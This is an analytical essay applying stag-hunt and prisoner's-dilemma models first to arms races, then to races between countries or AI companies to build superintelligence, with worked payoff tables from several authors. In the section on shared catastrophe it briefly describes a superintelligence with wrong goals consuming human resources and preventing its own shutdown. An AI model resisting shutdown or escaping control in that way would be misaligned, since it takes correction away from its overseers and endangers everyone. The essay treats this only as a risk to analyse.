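Doubt does not always spread this far. If 5 per cent of governments always build and all the others have costs between 6 and 8, the first step gives only governments with costs below 0.88 a reason to build, and none of the others has a cost that low. Baliga and Sjöström show that the whole chain follows if, for every cost c, the chance that a government's cost is below c is at least c/d. There have to be enough governments at each level of reluctance to lead those at the next level to build. The chain would also break in the example if everyone knew that one particular government had a cost above 0.88.

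Jervis argued in 1978 that such spirals happen partly because the people involved do not understand them. In the model, the governments understand the spiral perfectly and build anyway. Few real officials reason through eight steps about what a rival expects them to expect, but they might come to act the same way through experience, as the Texas students did.

Doubt can spread between parties who know they share the same interests if each is slightly unsure of the facts. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) analyzes games in which the payoffs are random and each player sees them with a small error. As the errors approach zero, players who rule out every choice that cannot be worthwhile end up making the risk-dominant choice.

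A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the result with two parties deciding whether to invest. In a standard version, each earns x if both invest, x − 1 if it invests alone, and nothing if it stays out. If x is 0.4 and both know it exactly, both investing is an equilibrium in which each earns 0.4. Now suppose each sees x with a tiny error.

Someone who sees a figure below 0 stays out, because the project would lose money even with a partner. Someone who sees a figure just above 0 also stays out, because they think there is about an even chance that the partner saw one below 0, and a tiny profit isn't worth that risk. The same reasoning applies to each slightly higher figure up to one half, where the profit is large enough to justify an even chance of investing alone. At 0.4, neither person invests, though both are practically certain that investing together would be profitable.

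This argument leads to the risk-dominant choice because both players observe the same fact, so each can infer that the other's reading is close to his own. In Baliga and Sjöström, the two governments' costs are unrelated, and doubt can prevent peace even where peace is risk dominant. Both results assume perfectly logical players. Dal Bó and colleagues found people cooperating in games where this logic rules it out, so the results describe a pressure against cooperation but don't establish that it must fail.

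### Signals that the two sides read differently

Those models have only one round, so nobody can learn from what the other has done. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* extends the interaction over time. Mistrust is doubt about the other side's type, and misperception is error in seeing what it does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen, or how far it now trusts you.

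In the basic game, "normal" states have stag hunt payoffs and "bad" states always act aggressively. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, two normal states that choose at the same time can keep the peace only if each believes there is at most a one-third chance that the other is bad. Trust on one side is not enough, because if everyone knows that A is normal but A seriously doubts that B is, A will arm, and B, expecting this, will arm too.

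Moving in turn can make peace easier. If B sees A's move before choosing, B will defect in response to a defection, so A can no longer get 3 by defecting on a cooperator. Defecting now gives A a certain 2, while cooperating gives A 4 if B is normal and 0 if B is bad. The confidence A needs that B is normal therefore falls from two-thirds to one half, provided that B sees A's move correctly.

In a repeated version of this game, the states take turns to go first. In one example, both are normal, each at first sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the second state will mistake restraint for aggression. With the same payoffs, the state moving first should hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than about 47 per cent likely to be bad.

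In the first round A holds back, but B mistakes this for aggression. Bad states always look aggressive and normal ones do so only 5 per cent of the time, so B's estimate of the chance that A is bad rises from 10 to 69 per cent. When B goes first, it acts aggressively. A doesn't know that B misread it. It allows for that possibility, and for the possibility that it has just misread B, but one or the other would happen only about 10 per cent of the time. A's estimate of the chance that B is bad therefore rises to 53 per cent, which is over the limit, so A acts aggressively from then on and B does the same. Neither learns anything more, because a normal state that has lost trust behaves exactly like a bad one.

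If A could see that B had misread the first move, A would understand why B had turned aggressive and would keep holding back until B correctly saw that it was doing so. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* proves that two normal states with shared signals always reach peace eventually. A channel for rivals to tell each other what they think they saw might therefore be more valuable than better surveillance.

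Better surveillance can make a mistake more damaging. If B misread restraint only 1 per cent of the time, a single misreading would raise its estimate that the other side is bad from 10 to 92 per cent. In a version where each generation knows only the other side's latest move, conflict comes in cycles. After enough time, hostility is weak evidence of who is bad, because any of many accidents may have started it, and one side eventually risks an overture. As misreadings become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, so the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero. The main example is the recurring civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which began in 1851. Hard-liners negotiated the power-sharing deal of 1957, so softer aims are not the obvious explanation for the peace.

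These traps depend on the assumption that the states care only about the current round. A state that looked further ahead might hold back once or twice after a hostile signal to find out what the other would do, as in the limited disarmament initiatives that Plous recommended. The traps therefore best fit leaders who cannot risk one bad year.

### Whether talk helps

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that two hunters who would both like to hunt stag may find it worthless to tell each other so. In his example, each player gets 9 if both cooperate (R) and 7 if both defect (P), while a player who defects alone gets 8 (T) and one who cooperates alone gets 0 (S). A player who intends to defect gets 8 if the other cooperates and 7 if not, so he too will promise to cooperate. Since everybody makes the promise whatever they plan, it carries no information. A listener needs a good deal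 of information, because cooperating is the better choice only if he is more than seven-eighths confident that the other player will cooperate.

The objection that a player who plans to defect will falsely promise to cooperate depends on T, the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates, being larger than P, the payoff when both defect. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt both are 3, so a man who plans to hunt hare doesn't care what his partner does and has no reason to lie. In the last of Battalio's three games T was 35 and P was 40, so a defector would want the other player to defect too and would have a reason to be honest. In an arms race, though, each side would like its rival to disarm whatever its own plans, so a side that plans to keep its weapons has a reason to lie.

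In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) tested Aumann's argument and found support for it. Talk worked less reliably where players strictly preferred the other to cooperate, and even informative messages did not always lead to the better equilibrium. One of their games had payoffs in the proportions 10, 9, 7 and 0. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, when players could not talk, about half cooperated in the first round of this game and none did by the eighth. Even a fragile agreement may therefore be better than no communication in such a game.

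Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can be informative even in an arms race. Before choosing whether to arm, each government sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message, and neither message is binding. In the equilibrium they describe, the toughest governments pose as doves by sending the conciliatory message, while governments of intermediate toughness send the aggressive one.

| Messages | What the governments then do |
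|---|---|
| Both aggressive | Neither builds |
| One of each | Both build |
| Both conciliatory | The very tough build and the normal do not |

Very tough governments sound conciliatory because they want to arm against a rival that doesn't. Normal governments, which have the highest costs, sound conciliatory because they most want to avoid an arms race and will accept some risk of betrayal. Governments in the middle dislike that risk more than the cost of building weapons. They sound aggressive, which provokes more arms races but means they always know what the other side will do.

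Removing these governments from the conciliatory group stops doubt from spreading, because they linked the very tough governments to the normal ones. With the numbers used earlier, 64 per cent of governments are normal, 17 per cent are in the middle and 19 per cent are very tough. Both sides then refrain from building about 44 per cent of the time, whereas without talk both always build. If µ were 0.01, so that only one government in 800 would always build, both would refrain 85 per cent of the time.

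Even in Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk does not guarantee cooperation, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Baliga and Sjöström match the three kinds of government in the model to historical cases. Britain sincerely proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that he did not intend to keep, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire before concluding successful arms control talks. These cases show that very different governments can use conciliatory words, but they are weaker evidence that leaders choose their words for the reasons in the model.

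Talk would also do nothing in the model if both sides were known to prefer arming whatever the other did.

### Inspection and secrecy

If a rival's promise to disarm is not enough, a government can ask for inspections. These can warn a state that disarms alone in time for it to limit the damage. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose that a warning raises S, the payoff from disarming alone, from 0 to 1. Fear halves, and the confidence a state needs that its rival will also disarm falls from two-thirds to one half.

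Inspectors who can confirm that there are no hidden missiles may also learn where the air defences are. If this knowledge helps a state that arms while its rival holds back, it raises T, the payoff from doing so.

| What a defector gains from inspection | T | R | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5/6 |
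| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | None is enough |

If the secrets are worth 0.5, inspection has no net effect on the prospects for cooperation, and if they are worth 0.8, it makes cooperation harder. In the last row, inspection creates a prisoner's dilemma that the two states did not face before. A government that turns inspectors away may therefore be hiding a violation, or it may be keeping its rival from gaining a reason to attack. Other states cannot tell which, so the refusal adds to the mistrust that inspection was supposed to remove.

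An arms control agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side under inspection, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. They traced the problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

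How bad the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors have to look at. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how the missiles work, but inspectors have to enter buildings to verify a ban on something small, or on something whose banned and permitted uses look the same.

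## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the game between AI developers

Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive tasks, does not exist yet, but many people already describe a race to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's recent declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people.

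### The racing argument

The usual case for racing has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If we do not build superintelligence, a rival will.
2. That would be worse for us than building it ourselves.
3. So we must build it first.

"We" may be a country, most often the United States with China as its rival, or a company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors.

Both premises are about a rival who builds. If true, they establish fear (P above S), but not what we should do if the rival were willing to hold back. A stag hunter who is sure his partner is about to chase a hare could reason the same way. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, its supporters also need the premise that we would gain by building even if the rival did not (T above R).

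Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out a fuller version of the argument, which they reject. It assumes that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. They represent this view with a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0.

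They first object that a race would increase several risks, including nuclear war and AI that nobody can control, so they lower P from 2 to 1. The dilemma remains because T is still above R. They then question how much winning would be worth, since domination might require a long lead, and a rival could shorten that lead by stealing the leader's AI or sabotaging its data centres. They therefore lower T from 4 to 3.

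T now equals R, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than holding back. A player who is certain that the other will hold back gets 3 either way, and a player with any doubt does better to race, since racing against a racer gives 1 instead of 0. They intend the numbers only as rankings, and they also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, which could raise R above T.

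A more direct way to reach that result is to include the danger of racing alone. In their tables, the danger of racing mainly lowers the payoff when both sides race, but a country that raced alone could also lose control of its AI.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results, so, as Rendall and colleagues point out, they largely don't know why a system behaves as they want. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could be dangerous without being hostile, because it might use up resources that people need. If it could also prevent anyone from switching it off, it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. States in earlier arms races risked being overtaken or provoking a war, but in a race to build superintelligence, the technology itself could be disastrous for every state.

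Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. The simplest models therefore leave the probability open and ask how the game changes with it.

### Grace's three races

Grace described three such games in 2022. In the arms race, a side that builds weapons loses 1, but if it builds alone it takes everything the other side has, which is worth 10. In the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both sides lose 10 and each builder loses another 1. In the safety-or-suicide race, if anyone builds, everything is destroyed with probability p, which Grace sets at 50 per cent. Otherwise the game continues as in the arms race.

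| Your payoff | Arms race (p = 0) | Safety-or-suicide race (p = 0.5) | Suicide race (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone build (T) | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| The other alone builds (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, each player does better by not building, regardless of what the other does, so having a rival is no reason to race. In the game in the middle column, each player does best by copying the other.

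Grace does not calculate where one game turns into the next, but her numbers determine it. A lone builder pays 1, loses 10 with probability p and gains 10 otherwise, so

T = −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p.

If both build, each loses 1 by building and another 10 with probability p, so P = −1 − 10p. A side that holds back while the other builds loses 10 either to the catastrophe or to the winner, so S = −10 for any p.

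Since R is 0, temptation is 9 − 20p, which is positive until p reaches 0.45. Fear, P − S, is 9 − 10p, which is positive until p reaches 0.9. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.45, a stag hunt when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and a harmony game when p is above 0.9.

| Chance of catastrophe | Temptation | Fear | Game | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
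| 50% | −1 | 4 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 60% | −3 | 3 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 80% | −7 | 1 | Stag hunt | 12.5% |
| 95% | −10 | −0.5 | Harmony game | None is needed |

As the risk of catastrophe rises, the temptation to build when the rival holds back falls twice as fast as the fear of holding back while the rival builds. A player who builds alone creates the danger, but one who builds when the rival is building anyway adds nothing to it in this model, because the chance of catastrophe is the same for one builder as for two.

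This becomes clearer if the catastrophe is much worse than defeat. Grace warns that her numbers are made up, and that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If the catastrophe cost each side 90 instead of 10, temptation would be 9 − 100p and would disappear at a risk of 9 per cent. Fear would still be 9 − 10p, so the stag hunt would cover everything from 9 to 90 per cent. In this model, making the catastrophe worse can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a harmony game. At any risk below 90 per cent, a government that expects its rival to build will want to build too, however bad the catastrophe would be.

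In these games the only way to reduce the danger is not to build AI. Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everything and another 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. Your rival puts all its effort into speed. You can do the same and have an even chance of finishing first, or put all your effort into safety and be certain to lose the race.

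Grace found that you do best by choosing safety. She assumed that half the benefit of your safety work passes to your rival, so the AI that wins is halfway to being fully safe. In her example, this is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety, even though the rival has a 5 per cent chance of using a safe AI badly. The result would change if the rival ignored your research. Grace says the models probably aren't very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice. The models are better evidence that the answer isn't obvious than that either answer is right.

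### Racing, and having a reason to race

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI companies could be racing without being in an arms race. Many people object that the companies are obviously racing, and Grace responds by comparing them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and any who want a prize are making a mistake.

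As with the idle neighbours beside the undrained meadow, we can't tell from the companies' behaviour what either would do if the other stopped. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the need to win to justify imposing great risks on others and not trying to negotiate. Both justifications require that the incentives reward racing, not just that people race.

Her other comparison is with several cities, each racing to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or soldiers, so a city is not necessarily wise to bring in the biggest one just because other cities are bringing in theirs.

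The comparison is right about temptation but understates fear, because the soldiers in a Trojan horse attack only the city that let them in. Suppose, using Grace's numbers from 2022, that each horse has a 50 per cent chance of being full of soldiers, and also that a ruined city leaves nothing to plunder.

| When the other city brings in a horse | You keep yours out | You bring yours in |
|---|---|---|
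| Soldiers ruin only the city that admits them | −5 | −6 |
| Soldiers from any horse ruin both cities | −10 | −6 |

If each city risks only itself, you do better to keep your gates shut, since half the time your enemy will destroy itself. You do better to compete for the treasure if any horse can ruin everybody, because the second row still assumes that two horses are no more dangerous than one, so keeping yours out doesn't protect you. A shared risk therefore makes it harder to stay out of the contest than a private one does, although it gives everyone a stronger reason to want the whole contest stopped.

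Grace's 2023 essay in *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, gives a better analogy for shared danger. A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob may be about to sprint, and would do it less carefully. This person does not want to sprint if Bob will walk. The danger comes from doubt about what Bob will do, and perhaps from the person overestimating their own care.

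### Winning, losing and doom

In August 2026 Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, posted *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which presents a model that separates the value of winning from the harms of losing and of catastrophe. It was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation then keeps the peace. Ash wrote that if those who fear AI are right, building it and firing it are the same action. A country that has held back will have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

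Papenhausen replies that building nuclear weapons and firing them are different games. The post's example of building them is a prisoner's dilemma, in which weapons cost 1 and a side that has them alone takes 2 from the other. Its example of firing them is a stag hunt, in which a country gets 0 if nobody fires, −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike, and −5 if it is struck without having struck. Papenhausen argues that building superintelligence resembles firing the weapons, because a country that builds it alone may bring disaster on itself.

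The model has four quantities. Winning the race with an AI that does what its builder intends is worth W. Losing to such an AI is worth L. D is the payoff to both sides if the winner loses control of its AI, and p is the probability of that. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters. The remaining payoffs are

T = (1 − p)W + pD

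P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

S = (1 − p)L + pD.

Since D is negative, let |D| stand for its size. Building against a rival who has paused stops being profitable when the expected loss from doom, p|D|, exceeds the expected gain from winning, (1 − p)W. That happens when

p > W/(W + |D|).

The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, so Ash's figure is roughly right for that case. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen thinks nine is conservative, because doom means a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction.

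L does not appear in the threshold, because a side cannot lose a race to a rival who has paused. The prospect of living under a rival's superintelligence, however terrible, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument for racing is about how bad it would be to lose. If Papenhausen's model is right, that is not a reason to expect either side to break a pause it trusts the other to keep.

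They do help to show how much trust a pause needs. Fear in this model is (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which grows as losing gets worse. The table below gives the required confidence when W is 1 and D is −9. (The percentages are worked for this reference from Papenhausen's payoffs, and do not come from the post.)

| Chance of doom | Required confidence if L = −1 | Required confidence if L = −5 |
|---|---|---|
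| 5% | None is enough | None is enough |
| 11% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

If the chance of doom is 20 per cent, for example, a lone builder's expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so when the rival pauses, pausing is better by 1. With L at −1, fear is 0.8 and the required confidence is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent. With L at −5, fear is 2.4 and the required confidence is 2.4/3.4, or 71 per cent.

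Crossing the threshold therefore makes less difference than the new name suggests. Two governments that put the chance of doom at 11 per cent are in a stag hunt, but neither would pause unless it was at least 90 per cent sure that the other would too. Papenhausen says that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Ash's worry about a rival who builds in secret is a problem of this kind. With L at −5 and an 11 per cent chance of doom, a government that saw a 5 per cent chance of a secret programme would do better to build.

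The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an agreement to hold back would be very unstable in a tight race because each side would have an incentive to break out and would fear that others would act on the same incentive. Both reasons hold in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, however, neither side has an incentive to break out while the other holds back, and each fears that the other will break out only if it suspects that the other is unusually reckless, has misjudged the danger or doubts its partner's restraint.

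The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The description is meant to show why deterrence cannot stop the race. But mistrustful governments in a stag hunt would behave the same way, so the description does not rule out that assurance could help them.

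The two sides may also disagree about p. Suppose W is 1, L is −1 and D is −9, and one government thinks the chance of doom is 5 per cent while the other thinks it is 20 per cent. The first will build whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from pausing, so it will build as well, even though it believes the race has a one in five chance of killing everyone. Better evidence about the danger might help these two governments more than better inspection.

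### A less terrible defeat

One reader of Papenhausen's post objected that a rival who won would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and might share many of their values. Grace had written about the same dispute in 2022, as an imagined conversation with a friend. In it, Grace suggests that almost any group of people with a superintelligence to help them would have a similar chance of making a good world. The friend replies that the rival might be more foolish and permanently impose a badly thought-out version of its values. The friend adds that with the whole future at stake, even a small difference between the sides could justify racing.

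If losing the race is less bad for the loser, a pause needs less trust. Suppose a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that winning safely is worth 1 (W), losing safely is worth −1 (L) and catastrophe is worth −9 (D). A developer then needs to be at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. Raising L to 0 lowers the required confidence to 29 per cent. If the loser shared in the benefits, so that L was 0.5, it would be 17 per cent.

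At low levels of risk, though, a milder defeat makes both sides more willing to race. Papenhausen pointed out that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the two sides may prefer a race to a pause. With L at 0.5, each side gets 0.75 on average from a race that ends safely. Below a 7.7 per cent chance of doom, both sides therefore prefer racing to pausing, and the game is deadlock. Between 7.7 and 10 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent it is a stag hunt as before.

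The same reader noticed that leaders may fare worse than their citizens if a rival wins. A rival with a superintelligence might eventually produce a good future for almost everyone, but its political enemies could suffer badly first. A president might therefore put L at −5 when most voters would put it at −1. At a 20 per cent chance of doom, a president who was 60 per cent sure that the rival would hold back would keep building, though the voters would do better to pause. In her *Time* essay, Grace makes a similar point about companies. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

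### A prize larger than the loss

The threshold also depends on W, and several people think Papenhausen's examples set W too low. One reader suggested that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from doom, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes. If W were nine times |D|, building alone would be worth the risk until the chance of doom reached 90 per cent. The reader doubted that real leaders make decisions by such calculations, but added that they might have a personal stake, since a leader who would otherwise die of old age might live almost indefinitely if superintelligence arrived soon and went well.

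The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this line of thought in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

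Suppose a leader expects to live another 30 years, or another 300 if a superintelligence goes well. Success would add 270 years to the leader's life, and doom would take away 30. A leader who cares only about living longer would therefore expect to gain by building alone as long as the chance of doom is below 270/300, or 90 per cent.

That does not restore the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that losing the race would mean death for the leader, so that L is −30. With an even chance of winning, a race that ends safely is worth 120 years on average, so two such leaders would both prefer racing to pausing until the chance of doom reached 80 per cent. Over most of the range of risk, they are in deadlock. If a rival's AI would cure old age for everyone, they would benefit without winning, so they would want somebody to build it but would have little reason to race each other.

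In such a case, neither leader has missed a shared gain. The conflict is between the leaders and everyone who would rather wait, including people too young to need the treatment soon. Häggström, who is 58 and so has something to gain from Bostrom's argument, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

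The argument also depends on what waiting would achieve. Suppose that the chance of doom is 20 per cent now and would be 10 per cent after five more years of safety research. Building now gives the leader an expected 0.8 × 300 = 240 years. Waiting gives about 257 years to a leader with a 95 per cent chance of surviving the delay, but only about 189 to an older leader with a 70 per cent chance, so only the first should wait. Two leaders who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about a five-year pause because one was older.

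Papenhausen replied that most people in government do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI laboratories might. The reader thought governments would start to do so around when they began to take extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. If so, convincing a government of the danger would not reliably make it more cautious, because it might raise the government's estimates of both W and p.

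### A second AI

Papenhausen's model assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, because a safe one can prevent or defeat any dangerous one that comes later. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two possibly unequal states, but they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. Papenhausen accepted in the comments that this possibility could produce a harmony game over a wide range of risks.

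Suppose that when both sides build and the first AI is safe, the second still has a probability r of causing doom. Joining a race then adds to the danger. If the chance of doom from the first AI is 20 per cent and r is also 20 per cent, the total chance of doom when both build is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. With W at 1, L at −1 and D at −9, a side whose rival is building expects −2.6 if it stays out and −3.24 if it joins, so it does better to pause even when it is certain that the rival will not.

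With these values of W, L and D, a side does better to stay out of a rival's race whenever r is above one in nine. If L is −5, r has to be above three in seven. In both cases, the game is a harmony game only if p is also above the 10 per cent threshold. Below that, a side would still be tempted to build when nobody else did.

Whether r could be that large depends on how much power the first superintelligence gives its owner. If the winner can shut down every other project in the world, r is close to zero, but losing is also worse, because the winner could do as it liked with the losers. At a 20 per cent chance of doom, with L at −5 and r at zero, each side needs to be 71 per cent sure that the other will pause before it pauses itself. If the winner's power is more limited, L may be closer to −1, and the loser can go on to build a dangerous AI of its own. Supporters of racing usually assume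 complete domination when they describe how bad losing would be, so they can't also claim that joining the race would be safe because no single AI would be decisive.

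## What formal models of a race between states find

In Grace's and Papenhausen's games, each side has two choices and an equal chance of winning. Other researchers have modelled developers who choose how careful to be, start from unequal positions or decide again every year. They disagree about whether the result is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the disagreement is about what one side can achieve by holding back when the other does not.

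### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point for later models. Each team in its model has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

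Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5 and e is 1, and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.0067 from winning more often. It loses only 0.005 from the extra risk, because it would have won only half the time anyway. Both teams therefore keep cutting until their safety level is 0.75. Each still wins half the time but now expects only 0.375, so both would be better off if both stayed completely safe.

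The chance of disaster depends on how many teams there are, how much they dislike losing to each other, and what they know. These figures are for a µ of 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowledge of the teams' skills increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all skills are public, the leading team can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes more risks when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

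In this model, a disaster and a rival's success are equally bad at the maximum enmity of 1, so a disaster would leave a losing team no worse off. This leaves out the possibility that matters most for an apparent dilemma, that a disaster might be much worse than defeat.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a dilemma only at intermediate levels of risk. In their main example, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. If the prize is large and can be won soon, and the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent, everyone does better when all are unsafe. Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads by itself as developers copy whoever is doing well. In between, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe. They concluded that regulation is needed only in this middle range.

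The middle range contains both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Suppose two safe developers share a prize worth 1 per unit of time, so each one's payoff, R, is 0.5. A lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, if it survives. At a 50 per cent chance of disaster, its expected payoff, T, is 0.75, so a developer gains by being unsafe when the other is safe. At 70 per cent, T is 0.45, so neither would gain by being unsafe alone, but each needs to be at least 82 per cent confident that the other will be safe before safety is its better choice. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 67 per cent, and above that, assurance that the other will be safe could replace regulation.

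### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the argument for racing and try to show that those assumptions make racing a mistake. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. It also assumes that governments are rational, know about this advantage and care most about survival.

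If so, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

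An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous to lose control of. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways to control the AI. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

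This is a good reply to someone who accepts all the assumptions behind racing. Someone who expects only a modest military advantage has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear these dangers.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and illustrate it with this matrix.

| | Second state cooperates | Second state defects |
|---|---|---|
| First state cooperates | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
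| First state defects | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoff table matches the text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff, though normally it is the row player's. The text says that a state does better to defect if the other defects. Under the normal convention, a state would get 2 for cooperating alone and 0 for defecting alone, so cooperating would be dominant and this would be a harmony game. With the column player's payoff first, T, R, P and S are 2, 10, 1 and 0, and each state needs to be only 11 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. This would support their view that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

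In their own, much less encouraging example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination, outcomes it considers equally bad. It builds because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance.

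In this example, the United States has no reason to build if China will not, because building would add a 10 per cent risk of losing control without avoiding any other risk. But it needs to be 90 per cent confident of Chinese restraint before holding back, and it is only 80 per cent confident. In general, if the United States is sure to finish first, the required confidence is 100 per cent minus the chance of losing control. A 50 per cent chance of losing control would lower the required confidence to 50 per cent, still far above the 11 per cent in the matrix.

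The choice also depends on how bad loss of control would be compared with domination. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of going out of control, and the United States cares only about avoiding disaster. If it thinks loss of control is more than 2¼ times as bad as domination, it should hold back even if there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build.

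### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple condition for when the dilemma is real. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by paying less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build it and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

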